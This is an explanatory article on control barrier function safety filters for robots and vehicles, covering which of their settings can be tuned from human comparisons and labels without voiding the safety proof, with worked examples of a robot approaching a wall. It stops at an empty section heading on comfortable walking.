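# Tuning safety filters to human preferences: what can be learned from people without losing the safety proof

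## What is a safety filter, and what does it guarantee?

A safety filter is a layer of software between the part of a control system that pursues a task and the motors or brakes that carry out its commands. It lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes it as an automatic process that monitors a machine while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Engineers have tried such filters on cars, drones, walking robots and robot arms. The filters attract interest partly because a controller trained by machine learning may drive or walk well but have no formal guarantee of safety. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) argues for using them for this reason.

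With a safety filter, one team can write or train the controller that does the job, called the nominal controller, and leave safety to the filter, which comes with a mathematical proof. The proof leaves the designer free to choose how cautiously the machine behaves near danger, but cautious choices make it slow or timid. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. Researchers have used data from people to try to improve this choice.

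### States, commands and safe sets

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that suffices to predict its motion, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The command u is whatever the controller can set at each instant, for example a torque or an acceleration. The dynamics are the equation that links the two to motion, and most work on the filters described here uses the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

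Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the machine's motion with zero command, and g(x) gives the effect of the command.

A bad command seldom causes a crash at once. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) gives the example of a car whose steering fails to match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state from which no steering can keep it there. A filter that ruled out only the crash would act too late. The theory therefore distinguishes the states that the designer forbids, such as collisions, from a safe set, which is a set of states from which the machine can avoid the forbidden ones indefinitely. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is outside every safe set, even though it has not yet hit anything. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and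 colleagues, 2026) computes the largest possible safe set for a small model car on a race track. As the car's speed rises, the edge of the set moves inward from the track boundary, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

Engineers describe a safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the set consists of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every run that starts in the set never leaves it. In this literature, "safe" means only that the safe set is forward invariant, and does not cover comfort, efficiency or completing the task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a nominal controller that always brings a system to its target may no longer do so once a filter modifies its commands.

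### The barrier condition

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed when a set is invariant: at every point on its edge, h must not be falling. That result concerns the edge alone, so it gives no guidance to a machine that is still some way inside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the attempts to extend it inwards. Some earlier versions in effect required that h never fall anywhere, which is safe and far too strict, since a robot ten metres from a wall could then never come any closer. The modern version lets h fall, at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

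ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

The number α > 0 is the approach rate, in units of 1/s. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state, at least one allowed command satisfies this inequality. The general theory also allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh, provided they are zero when h is zero, but the linear form is common and makes the argument easiest to follow.

To see why the inequality keeps h from becoming negative, multiply h by the growing factor e^(αt). By the product rule, the rate of change of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh). The barrier condition makes the bracket zero or positive, so the product never decreases, and therefore

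h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If the run starts in the safe set, h(0) is at least zero and the right-hand side never drops below zero, so the margin can keep shrinking forever without becoming negative. The same inequality helps a machine that a gust or a modelling error has pushed just outside the set. There h is negative, so −αh is positive, and any command that meets the condition makes h rise again. Ames and colleagues stress the practical value of this recovery.

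The filter itself is a small optimisation problem, which a computer solves afresh at each control step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom(x)‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here u_nom is the nominal command, ∇h is the slope of h in each direction of the state, and the left side of the constraint is simply ḣ written out with the dynamics. The command appears in the constraint only to the first power, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve fast enough for real-time use. With no limits on the command there is even a formula, which Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, derive. Write q for ∇h(x)g(x), the sensitivity of ḣ to the command. Wherever q is not zero, the filtered command is

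u = u_nom + max(0, s)qᵀ, with s = −(ḣ(x, u_nom) + αh(x)) / ‖q‖².

When the nominal command already meets the condition, s is zero or negative and the filter passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough to the command to meet the condition.

There are two other well-known families of filter. A reachability-based filter first calculates, for each state, how close the machine would come to failure under the best possible control from then on. This gives the largest possible safe set. The filter leaves the nominal controller alone until the machine reaches the edge of that set, then switches to the best escape command, which can make the motion jerky. The classical calculation, done on a grid, suits only systems with few state variables. A predictive filter looks for a short plan whose first command is as close as possible to the nominal one and which leaves the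 machine able to stay safe afterwards. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this idea to cars driven near their physical limits. Wabersich and colleagues treat all three families as ways to keep a set invariant, and all three depend on a mathematical model of the machine.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall. Let h be the remaining clearance in metres, and let the command be the robot's speed v. The clearance shrinks at exactly the speed of the robot, so ḣ = −v, and the barrier condition −v ≥ −αh becomes

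v ≤ αh.

The filter outputs the smaller of the nominal speed and αh. At a clearance of h = 1 m, α = 0.5 allows speeds up to 0.5 m/s and α = 2 allows up to 2 m/s.

Suppose the robot starts 3 m from the wall and the nominal controller commands a steady 1 m/s. With α = 0.5, the filter starts to slow the robot at 2 m, and the robot takes about 7 seconds to come within 10 cm of the wall. With α = 2, the robot keeps full speed until it is half a metre away and comes within 10 cm in 3.3 seconds. In the model, the robot never touches the wall with either value of α.

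Both settings are provably safe, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a theoretical work on building controllers out of parts, notes in passing that the choice of α fixes which constraint the computer enforces, and that the results hold for any admissible choice. But α does affect how long the job takes, how the approach feels to someone standing by the wall, and how much room is left if the model is wrong. A designer therefore needs another basis for choosing α, which human data can provide.

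Real filters have more than one setting, because designers commonly add robustness margins to guard against disturbances and measurement errors. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) observe that when engineers design each part of a system for its own worst case, the assembled robot becomes extremely conservative. Engineers usually respond by adjusting the settings by eye until the robot moves acceptably. Cosner and colleagues say that this is hard even for experts and that in practice it means giving up some of the theoretical guarantee.

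### What the proof assumes

A safety proof guarantees only that a specified class of failures will not happen under stated conditions. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who sometimes object that such a proof promises the impossible. The proof's value depends on how well the stated conditions match the machine.

The filter computes ḣ from f and g, so its guarantee depends on that model being accurate. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, and altered its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter's model. h dropped below zero twice, meaning the Segway left its safe set. Alan and colleagues had the same problem with a full-size truck. Their filter kept a safe following distance in simulation when the vehicle ahead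 braked hard, but consistently failed to on the road, where the truck's acceleration lagged behind the commanded value and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². The designers had simplified the engine and brakes in their model, as designers usually do, which voided the guarantee until they added a suitable robustness margin.

The guarantee also requires exact measurement of the state. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct and continuous access to it, and Hsu and colleagues make a similar assumption for most of their review while calling it "always a simplification". In the wall example, if the sensor reads 10 cm too long, the filter still lets a robot that is touching the wall push into it, at 0.05 m/s with α = 0.5 and at 0.2 m/s with α = 2. The proof also assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next step. A robot that holds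 the speed αh for T seconds travels αhT, which exceeds the clearance h once αT is greater than 1. With α = 2, the robot can hit the wall if the update interval is longer than half a second.

The machine also needs strong enough brakes. The wall robot can reach any speed instantly, but a robot with mass cannot, so its braking power limits how large α can be. Braking power also affects whether the optimisation has a solution, which is a further condition. If h is a valid CBF for the commands available to the machine, a solution exists by definition, but Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) note that this is difficult to ensure when commands have limits. If the filter finds no admissible command, probably in a dangerous situation, it has nothing to send to the motors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisations as a requirement for a working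 filter.

The designer also has to choose the safe set correctly. Alan and colleagues show how a natural choice can fail for a pendulum that balances upright. This choice limits the pendulum's angle θ and angular speed θ̇ to the ellipse h = 1 − θ²/a² − θ̇²/b² ≥ 0, where a and b are the largest permitted angle and speed. At the largest angle, with the pendulum momentarily still, the motor's torque has no immediate effect on h, and the barrier condition (in the strict form they use) fails for every α. Subtracting θθ̇/(ab) from h fixes this by tilting the ellipse, so that the pendulum may reach its largest angles only while it is already swinging back. A set can also pass every mathematical check and still describe the wrong danger, because the proof takes h as given. If the designer left a glass door out of h, the filter will not stop a robot from driving into it.

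### What people can supply

Four kinds of human data recur in work on tuning filters. In a pairwise comparison, a person watches two runs and says which was better. A safety label is a person's judgement of whether a single run was safe or unsafe. A demonstration is a recorded run in which a person or an expert controller performs the task safely. In a directional correction, a person signals during a run which way to change the command, such as slower or further left, but not by how much.

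People are not consistent when they compare, and the standard way to allow for this is the logistic model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each setting a has a hidden score r(a), its utility to the person. Cosner and colleagues write the probability that the person prefers setting a₁ to setting a₂ as

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a₁) − r(a₂))/c)),

where c > 0 measures how noisy the answers are. With equal scores the person picks either one half of the time. If the run with α = 2 scores higher than the run with α = 0.5 by an amount c, the person picks the bolder run 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3c about 95% of the time. Learning works in the opposite direction. An algorithm starts from a record of choices and looks for scores that make those choices likely.

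The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore rank settings but can't show that the best one is acceptable. Safety labels supply a fixed point. Cosner and colleagues introduce a threshold β and model the chance that a person labels a setting unsafe by applying the same logistic curve to β − r(a), so a setting whose score equals β is labeled unsafe half of the time. This puts performance and safety on one scale, and it assumes that people always rank an unsafe run below a safe one, however quick or impressive the unsafe run was. A "safe" label records how a run looked to somebody, which is different from forward invariance, a property of every possible run from the safe set, including those nobody watched.

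To get from a finite number of observed runs to a claim about every state, a proof needs some limit on how abruptly things can change between the observations. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

that is, if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Suppose h equals 0.3 at a state in a demonstration and has Lipschitz constant 2. Then h cannot reach zero anywhere within a distance of 0.15 from that state, and one observation has covered a whole neighbourhood. For the wall robot the permitted speed αh has Lipschitz constant α, which is why the 10 cm sensor error was worth four times as much speed at α = 2 as at α = 0.5.

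The basic theory already uses this idea. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the commands from such an optimisation are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they have a finite constant of this kind. The equation of motion then has a well-defined solution, which the safety proof needs. With human data, the value of the constant also matters. If L is larger than necessary, each observation covers a smaller region of states, so people have to supply more observations. If L is too small, the calculation can certify unsafe states.

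## Which settings can be changed without breaking the proof?

The designer of the wall robot can change its nominal speed, its approach rate α, its robustness margins and the clearance it must keep. Some of these changes don't affect the safety proof. Others keep it valid only within a certified range, meaning the values for which the proof's conditions hold. A change can also weaken the guarantee by a calculable amount, or alter the safe set itself, so that the old guarantee applies to the wrong set. The effect depends on the machine as well as the setting. For example, α can be changed freely if the robot can change speed instantly, but only within limits if it has to brake.

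| Setting | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal speed | none | h ≥ 0 |
| α, if the robot can change speed instantly | α > 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| α, with brakes of 3 m/s² and 1 m of clearance | α ≤ 1.73 | h ≥ 0 |
| α, with a new command every Δt seconds | αΔt ≤ 1 | h ≥ 0 |
| Margin a, with sensor error up to ε | a ≥ αε | h ≥ 0 |
| The same margin, set lower | a < αε | h ≥ −(ε − a/α) |
| Margin φ, with disturbances up to δ | φ > 0 | h ≥ −δ²/(4φα) |
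| Required clearance, raised past the robot's position | the robot can back away | return to the new safe set |

### Settings that can take any value

The nominal controller is the easiest setting to change without breaking the proof. The wall robot's filter never lets the speed exceed αh, whatever the nominal speed is, and Alan and colleagues prove that a filter with a valid CBF is just as safe with any continuous nominal controller. Engineers can therefore retrain the nominal controller to suit people's tastes as often as they like. Retraining won't help someone who dislikes the last half-metre of the approach, though, because the filter sets the speed there.

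The approach rate α can also take any positive value, provided that commands are unlimited and affect h at every state. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves that α may differ from state to state. On the edge of the safe set, αh is zero for any α, so the barrier condition there always reduces to Nagumo's requirement that h must not be falling.

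The earlier proof also extends to an α that changes over time. Let A(t) be the integral of α from time 0 to t, and multiply h by e^(A(t)) in place of e^(αt). The product still never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−A(t)).

Suppose a robot starts 1 m from the wall and alternates every second between α = 0.5 and α = 2. After four seconds, A = 5 and the robot is still at least 6.7 mm from the wall.

α does have to stay finite. If it could grow in proportion to 1/h, the permitted speed αh would stay the same all the way in, and the robot would arrive at full speed and have to stop dead. Ong and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the command to be Lipschitz continuous. Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, prove a similar result for settings that change according to an equation of their own, and they confine those settings to a bounded set.

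In the optimal-decay filter that Ong and colleagues analyse, the optimisation computes the command and the approach rate together. For the wall robot it minimises

(v − v_nom)² + k(α − α₀)², subject to v ≤ αh and α ≥ α₀,

where α₀ is the preferred approach rate and k > 0 is the price of exceeding it. Take v_nom = 1 m/s, α₀ = 0.5 and k = 1. At a clearance of 1 m the ordinary filter allows 0.5 m/s, while this one raises α to 0.75 and allows 0.75 m/s. At 10 cm the two filters allow 0.05 and 0.059 m/s. The extra boldness fades near the wall because raising α there gains so little speed. Any positive k is safe, so k is one more setting that a designer can hand over to people's preferences.

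Parwana and Panagou show how varying α can bring the filter's response close to the one a person wants. Suppose the person wants the robot to move at 0.8 m/s when it is 1 m away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. No constant α gives both speeds, but α = 0.8 at the larger distance and α = 0.4 at the smaller one does. In general, α has to depend on the whole state, not just on h, because the desired command can differ between two states with the same h.

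The requirement that the command affect h everywhere excludes some systems, including the pendulum example of Alan and colleagues. The torque has no immediate effect on h along a line of states, so whether the barrier condition holds there depends on α. Even with unlimited torque, their proof covers α only up to 2 per second, which is the ratio of the two limits that define the safe set, 0.5 rad/s and 0.25 rad. Their formula shows that the condition holds on the part of that line inside the safe set for every positive α, but with α = 3 it fails once the angle reaches half a radian, well outside the set. A larger α would therefore keep the set invariant but lose part of the guaranteed recovery from outside it.

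### Settings with a certified range

A robot with mass can follow the speed limit v = αh only if its brakes are strong enough. Differentiating the limit gives the acceleration that the robot needs:

v̇ = αḣ = −αv = −α²h.

To follow the permitted speed, the robot has to brake at α²h, where h is the clearance. If its brakes can deliver 3 m/s² and the clearance is 1 m, α can be at most about 1.73. With α = 2, the robot would need to brake at 4 m/s², so it would exceed the permitted speed as soon as it tried to follow it.

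This limit assumes that the robot may already be moving at αh, or 1.73 m/s, when it is 1 m from the wall. If the nominal speed never exceeds 1 m/s, the robot first reaches the speed limit αh at a clearance of 1/α metres. The braking it needs there is α²/α = α, so the certified range grows to α ≤ 3. But the nominal speed can then no longer be changed freely, because raising it to 2 m/s reduces the certified range to α ≤ 1.5, even if the filter stays the same.

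The update interval Δt separately limits α, because the robot can reach the wall between updates if αΔt exceeds 1. This allows α up to 20 at 20 updates per second, where braking is the tighter limit, but only up to 1 at one update per second.

Robustness margins can fail by being too large. The margin φ, which guards against disturbances, changes the barrier condition to

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x) + φ‖q(x)‖²,

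where q = ∇h(x)g(x) is again the sensitivity of ḣ to the command. For the wall robot q = −1, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh − φ. A robot that is touching the wall must therefore back away at speed φ. If it can reverse at no more than 0.2 m/s, every φ above 0.2 leaves the filter without an admissible command, and if it cannot reverse at all, so does every positive φ.

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the exact limit for a general machine. In the notation used here it is

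φ ≤ (∇h(x)·f(x) + αh(x) + σ(x)) / ‖q(x)‖²,

where σ is the largest value of qu that the machine's allowed commands can produce. The bound must hold at every state in the safe set. If the expression in brackets is negative at some state, even φ = 0 fails there, and the designer has to change α, the safe set or the hardware.

Li and colleagues point out that earlier work chose the margin by trial and error and checked it only in particular scenarios. They propose a margin φ = φ₀e^(−λh), which shrinks as the machine moves away from the boundary of the safe set. Taking logarithms makes the condition at each state linear in ln φ₀ and λ, so the certified values form a region with straight edges. A standard linear program then finds the best point in that region. To extend the proof from a finite sample of states to the whole safe set, they add slack proportional to the sample spacing and the Lipschitz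 constants of the functions involved.

Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that could brake at up to 6 m/s², following a car that braked at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s. A hand-tuned margin sometimes called for accelerations beyond the car's limits. The computed margin stayed within them and gave the shortest following distance of the four designs they compared. Their bound is correct, but the published numbers do not satisfy it. On the edge of the safe set, with both cars at a steady 10 m/s, the bound allows φ up to about 4.3, but the chosen function gives about 179, and the filter they simulated would have no admissible command. They also use 0.2 as the Lipschitz constant of h, but h rises by one metre for every metre of following distance, so the constant must be at least 1.

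### Guarantees that weaken by a known amount

Suppose the wall robot measures its clearance with an error of at most ε. The filter works with a measured value ĥ, which can exceed the true h by ε. To compensate, the designer subtracts a margin a from the permitted speed, so that v ≤ αĥ − a. In the worst case

ḣ = −v ≥ −αh − (αε − a).

If a ≥ αε, the bracket is zero or negative and h stays at or above zero. A measurement-robust CBF generalises this idea to a function h for which some command still meets the barrier condition after the designer subtracts margins for measurement error.

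If a is smaller than αε, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let r = ε − a/α. The inequality is then ḣ ≥ −α(h + r), which is the ordinary barrier condition for h + r, so h + r never becomes negative. With ε = 0.1 m, α = 2 and a = 0.1 m/s, r is 0.05 m and the proof guarantees only h ≥ −0.05 m. A real robot could therefore hit the wall, but the designer can allow for this by drawing the boundary of the safe set 5 cm in front of it.

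For disturbances, suppose the machine receives u + d when the filter sends u, and that d never exceeds δ in size. A gust or a slow actuator could cause such a difference. The disturbance changes ḣ by qd, which is at worst −δ‖q‖. With the margin φ in the filter,

ḣ ≥ −αh + φ‖q‖² − δ‖q‖.

Completing the square in the last two terms gives

φ‖q‖² − δ‖q‖ = φ(‖q‖ − δ/(2φ))² − δ²/(4φ) ≥ −δ²/(4φ).

Therefore ḣ ≥ −α(h + δ²/(4φα)), and by the same argument as before

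h ≥ −δ²/(4φα).

This is input-to-state safety. The machine may leave the original safe set, but it stays in a slightly larger set whose size depends on the disturbance and shrinks back to the original as δ goes to zero. For the wall robot with δ = 0.2 m/s, φ = 0.1 and α = 2, the general formula gives h ≥ −0.05 m, and so does a direct calculation with q = −1. With φ = 0.2, the direct calculation gives h ≥ 0, while the formula gives h ≥ −0.025 m. The formula's bound is looser because it has to hold for every possible value of q.

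A larger α improves the disturbance bound, because a machine that has left the safe set returns to it faster. It worsens the bound for measurement error, because the filter allows more extra speed for each centimetre of error. Whether a larger α reduces safety therefore depends on whether the machine is subject to disturbances or measurement error.

Two filters with the same guarantee can also behave quite differently. Alan and colleagues compare several margins on a pendulum with disturbances of up to 0.75 N·m. A constant margin of φ = 6.7 guarantees h ≥ −0.1, and so does a fading margin that equals 2 at the edge of the safe set. At the upright position, where h = 1, the constant margin is still 6.7, while the fading one is nearly zero. The only rule is that the margin must never increase as h increases. A designer could let people choose between these two filters without weakening the worst-case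 bound. A fading margin that equals 0.25 at the edge guarantees only h ≥ −0.55.

### The combined theorem

A real filter has to cope with measurement errors and disturbances together. Cosner and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both, for a machine that knows its own state and only estimates its surroundings. Let ρ stand for the facts about the surroundings that affect safety, such as the positions of obstacles, and let ρ̂ be an estimate that is wrong by at most ε. Write p(x, ρ) for ∇h·f and q(x, ρ) for ∇h·g. The filter enforces

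p(x, ρ̂) + q(x, ρ̂)u − φ‖q(x, ρ̂)‖² − a − b‖u‖ ≥ −αh(x, ρ̂).

The margin a is a fixed allowance for measurement error, and b‖u‖ is an allowance that grows with the size of the command. (These have nothing to do with the pendulum's limits of the same names.)

**Theorem.** Let L_p, L_q, L_h and L_Q be the Lipschitz constants of p, q, h and ‖q‖² with respect to ρ. Suppose that for every state and every estimate some command satisfies the condition above strictly, that disturbances never exceed δ, and that

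a ≥ ε(L_p + αL_h + φL_Q) and b ≥ εL_q.

Then there is a controller that keeps the machine in the set of states with h(x, ρ) ≥ −δ²/(4φα), if it starts there.

**Proof.** Fix a state x and a command u that satisfies the filter's condition, and define

F(ρ) = p(x, ρ) + q(x, ρ)u − φ‖q(x, ρ)‖² + αh(x, ρ).

The condition states that F(ρ̂) ≥ a + b‖u‖. Now replace the estimate ρ̂ by the true ρ. The two differ by at most ε, so p changes by at most εL_p, αh by at most εαL_h, φ‖q‖² by at most εφL_Q, and qu by at most εL_q‖u‖. The first three changes add up to no more than a, and the last is no more than b‖u‖. Hence

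F(ρ) ≥ F(ρ̂) − a − b‖u‖ ≥ 0.

So the command meets the disturbance-robust condition ḣ ≥ −αh + φ‖q‖² for the true surroundings, even though the filter used the estimate. The disturbance then changes ḣ by at worst −δ‖q‖, and completing the square gives the bound as before. ∎

For the wall robot, ρ is the position of the wall, p is zero, q is always −1, and L_h = 1, so the theorem requires a ≥ αε and allows b = 0. This agrees with the direct calculation.

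The required a contains the term αL_h, so it rises with α. Suppose a team has certified the wall robot with ε = 0.1 m, α = 1 and a = 0.1, and then learns that people prefer α = 1.5. The brakes allow that value, but the theorem now requires a = 0.15. If a stays at 0.1, the guarantee weakens from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ −0.033 m. Raising φ to guard against disturbances can also raise the a needed to cover measurement error, through the term φL_Q. This happens if the command's influence on h depends on where the obstacles are, as it does for a robot that steers around them. A designer therefore has to certify the combination (α, φ, a, b) rather than each setting separately.

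Watching the robot does not reveal which combinations of settings are certified. For the wall robot, a and φ each subtract a fixed amount from the permitted speed, so a robot with a = 0.2 and φ = 0.1 moves exactly like one with a = 0.1 and φ = 0.2. With α = 2 and ε = 0.1 m, the theorem covers only the first, and people could not tell the two apart through any number of pairwise comparisons.

Certified margins can require large commands. With α = 2, ε = 0.1 m, a = 0.2 and φ = 0.1, a robot that is touching the wall while its sensor reads 10 cm too short must reverse at 0.5 m/s. The margin b can leave the filter without a solution even when commands are unlimited. Each extra metre per second of reversing raises ḣ by 1 and the required margin by b, so if b is 1 or more, reversing faster doesn't help and no command is admissible close to the wall. Cosner and colleagues simulated a four-legged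 robot that made no progress towards its goal with worst-case values of a and b.

The theorem also depends on δ. On a legged robot, d includes the gap between the velocity the filter commands and the velocity the legs produce. Cosner and colleagues assume a walking controller that keeps this gap, including the error from updating the command only 20 times a second, below a fixed bound. If the true gap is twice the assumed δ, the possible intrusion into the unsafe region is four times as large.

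### Settings that redefine safety

Suppose a user raises the required clearance from 0.5 m to 1 m while the robot is 0.8 m from the wall. The robot's distance minus the required clearance, h, drops from 0.3 m to −0.2 m, so the robot is now outside its safe set without having moved. The proof now guarantees only that the robot recovers at the rate set by the barrier condition, h(t) ≥ −0.2e^(−αt). With α = 2, the robot must start backing away at 0.4 m/s or faster, and it comes within 1 cm of the required clearance in at most 1.5 seconds. With α = 0.5, this can take up to 6 seconds.

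Ong and colleagues prove that their filter returns the machine to the safe set when commands are unlimited, the preferred approach rate α₀ is positive, the safe set is closed and bounded, and the command affects h at every state the machine may have to return from. A robot that cannot reverse would have no admissible command at 0.8 m.

A gradual change avoids the problem. If the required clearance R rises over time and c is the actual clearance, then h = c − R and ḣ = −v − Ṙ, and the filter's condition becomes

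v ≤ α(c − R) − Ṙ.

A robot that satisfies this condition never leaves the moving safe set. If R rises at 0.1 m/s, the robot never has to back away faster than 0.1 m/s. Parwana and Panagou allow for safe sets that change with time in this way. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) does too, and it adapts robust filters to uncertain measurements while a machine runs.

Lowering the required clearance never puts the robot outside the safe set. The proof may still hold, but h ≥ 0 now permits positions that the earlier setting ruled out, so the same written guarantee describes different behaviour.

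### Several constraints at once

Most machines have to avoid more than one thing, and constraints that a machine can satisfy separately may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a person is walking towards the wall robot from behind at 1 m/s. Let h₁ be the clearance to the wall in front and h₂ the gap to the person. The wall requires v ≤ αh₁. The gap behind changes at the rate v − 1, so the person requires v ≥ 1 − αh₂. A speed that satisfies both exists only if

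α(h₁ + h₂) ≥ 1.

With h₁ = 0.4 m, h₂ = 0.6 m and the more cautious setting of α = 0.5, the robot would have to move at no more than 0.2 m/s and at least 0.7 m/s, which is impossible. With α = 2, any speed from −0.2 to 0.8 m/s meets both limits, but if the person keeps walking, no speed will after another half-second.

Parwana and Panagou call a set of constraints compatible at a state if some allowed command satisfies all of them, and they note that compatibility can fail even when commands have no limits. An earlier result showed that a filter with a single fixed constraint always has a solution if α is small enough, but they warn that this may not hold for moving constraints. The optimal-decay filter lets the optimisation raise α when it cannot otherwise find a solution, but this does not guarantee a solution at all later times if there are several constraints and commands have limits.

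Margins can also conflict. A robot between two fixed walls can always stand still, so the constraints are compatible without margins. With a margin φ on each, the robot must satisfy v ≤ αh₁ − φ and v ≥ −αh₂ + φ, which is possible only if α(h₁ + h₂) ≥ 2φ. With α = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the two clearances must add up to at least 40 cm. If they add up to less, no command is admissible, not even standing still.

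One response is to merge the constraints into a single function. Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, take the minimum of the separate functions, which is positive exactly when all of them are. The minimum has corners where its slope is undefined, so they replace it with a smooth function that lies slightly below it. For two constraints this is

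h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂)),

which is lower than the true minimum by at most ln 2/β. With β = 10 and distances in metres, that is 7 cm. So β is another setting that redefines the safe set, and a small value makes the set smaller than it needs to be.

Merging the functions simplifies the optimisation but doesn't give the robot more room to move. When the robot is halfway between the wall and the approaching person, moving forward adds as much clearance behind it as it removes in front. The command then has no effect on the merged function, and α still has much the same lower limit. Manda and colleagues accept that the merged function may not be a valid CBF and train a neural network to look for a smaller set in which the available commands are enough to keep the robot safe.

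### Changing settings while the machine runs

α can vary freely over time only if the robot can change speed instantly. For a robot with brakes the speed is part of the state, and the safe set consists of the states with v ≤ αh, so α helps to define the set. Suppose such a robot is 1 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s with α = 1.5. If a nervous bystander turns α down to 1, the permitted speed drops to 1 m/s at once and the robot is outside its safe set.

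A slower change can be safe. If α varies, differentiating v = αh gives

v̇ = α̇h − α²h,

and the braking that the robot needs is (α² − α̇)h. At α = 1.5 and h = 1 m, a constant α takes up 2.25 of the available 3 m/s². The remaining 0.75 m/s² lets α fall by at most 0.75 per second. The method of Parwana and Panagou includes the rates of change of the settings in the safety condition. It accepts any rule for updating the settings, even a rule of thumb, and replaces each proposed change with one that keeps the constraints compatible, where such a change exists. They describe their update rules as suboptimal, and say that finding a valid rule is about as hard as finding a valid CBF.

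Recent work on filters that adapt during operation mostly adapts them to physical measurements rather than to preferences. The margins that the proof requires depend on ε and δ, which describe the sensor and the wind. A person's request for a smaller margin doesn't change either one, but the designer can learn from the machine's data that the assumed worst case was too pessimistic.

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) shows how a filter can update its model parameters and keep its safety proof when the machine's commands are limited. The filter predicts where the machine would go if a backup controller known to be safe took over. It estimates the unknown parameters as the machine runs, keeps a proven bound on the error of each estimate, and tightens the safety condition by that bound. For the wall robot, the backup could be full braking,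 which from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2B) if the brakes deliver a deceleration of B. If the robot knows only that B is at least 2 m/s², it may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall. Once its data raise that lower bound to 2.9 m/s², it may approach at 2.4 m/s from the same distance with the same guarantee.

How much the margin can shrink depends on the error bound. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (2026) deals with machines that combine fast and slow motions, and assumes that the unknown parameter lies in a known interval. One example sets the margin by the largest distance from the current estimate to either end of the interval. This is always valid if the interval is correct, but the margin can never fall below half the interval's width, however good the estimate becomes. If the parameter can lie between 0 and 1 and its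 true value is 0.9, the error bound grows from 0.5 to 0.9 as the estimate moves from 0.5 to the true value. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) reports near-zero conservatism without requiring the machine to make special movements to learn its parameters. Its proof requires full measurement of the state and covers only uncertainties that the command can cancel directly.

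*Neural Barriers* (2026) describes physical experiments in which a neural network learned the effect of turbulent wind during the run. As data came in, the filter let the machine pass closer to obstacles than a filter with a fixed robust margin did. When the network learned only during the run, its predictions closely matched the measured disturbance from 35 seconds on. Starting the network with more data made the early part of the run steadier.

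## How do pairwise comparisons tune a filter?

Cosner and colleagues were the first to choose the settings of a CBF filter by asking a person which run looked better. Their filter uses the four settings from the combined theorem, which are the approach rate α and the margins φ, a and b. They let α range from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5, φ and a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and b from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. That makes 13,310 combinations, but a person has the patience to watch perhaps a hundred runs. An algorithm therefore has to estimate how much the person would like untried settings, and pick the next runs so that few are wasted.

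An engineer could instead write down a formula for good behaviour and let a computer maximise it. Cosner and colleagues avoid this because the right balance between caution and speed is hard to express as a number, and a badly chosen formula can give a high score to behaviour that nobody wants. Their algorithm, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the score of every setting tried so far from all the user's answers, and find the best one.
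2. Draw a random line through that setting in the four-dimensional space of settings, and collect the grid points closest to the line.
3. Estimate scores for these points and for all the settings already tried, leaving out any that look too likely to be unsafe.
4. Pick three settings by a random procedure called Thompson sampling.
5. Run the robot with each of them, and ask the user to compare the runs and to label each one safe or unsafe.

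### An algorithm for comfortable walking

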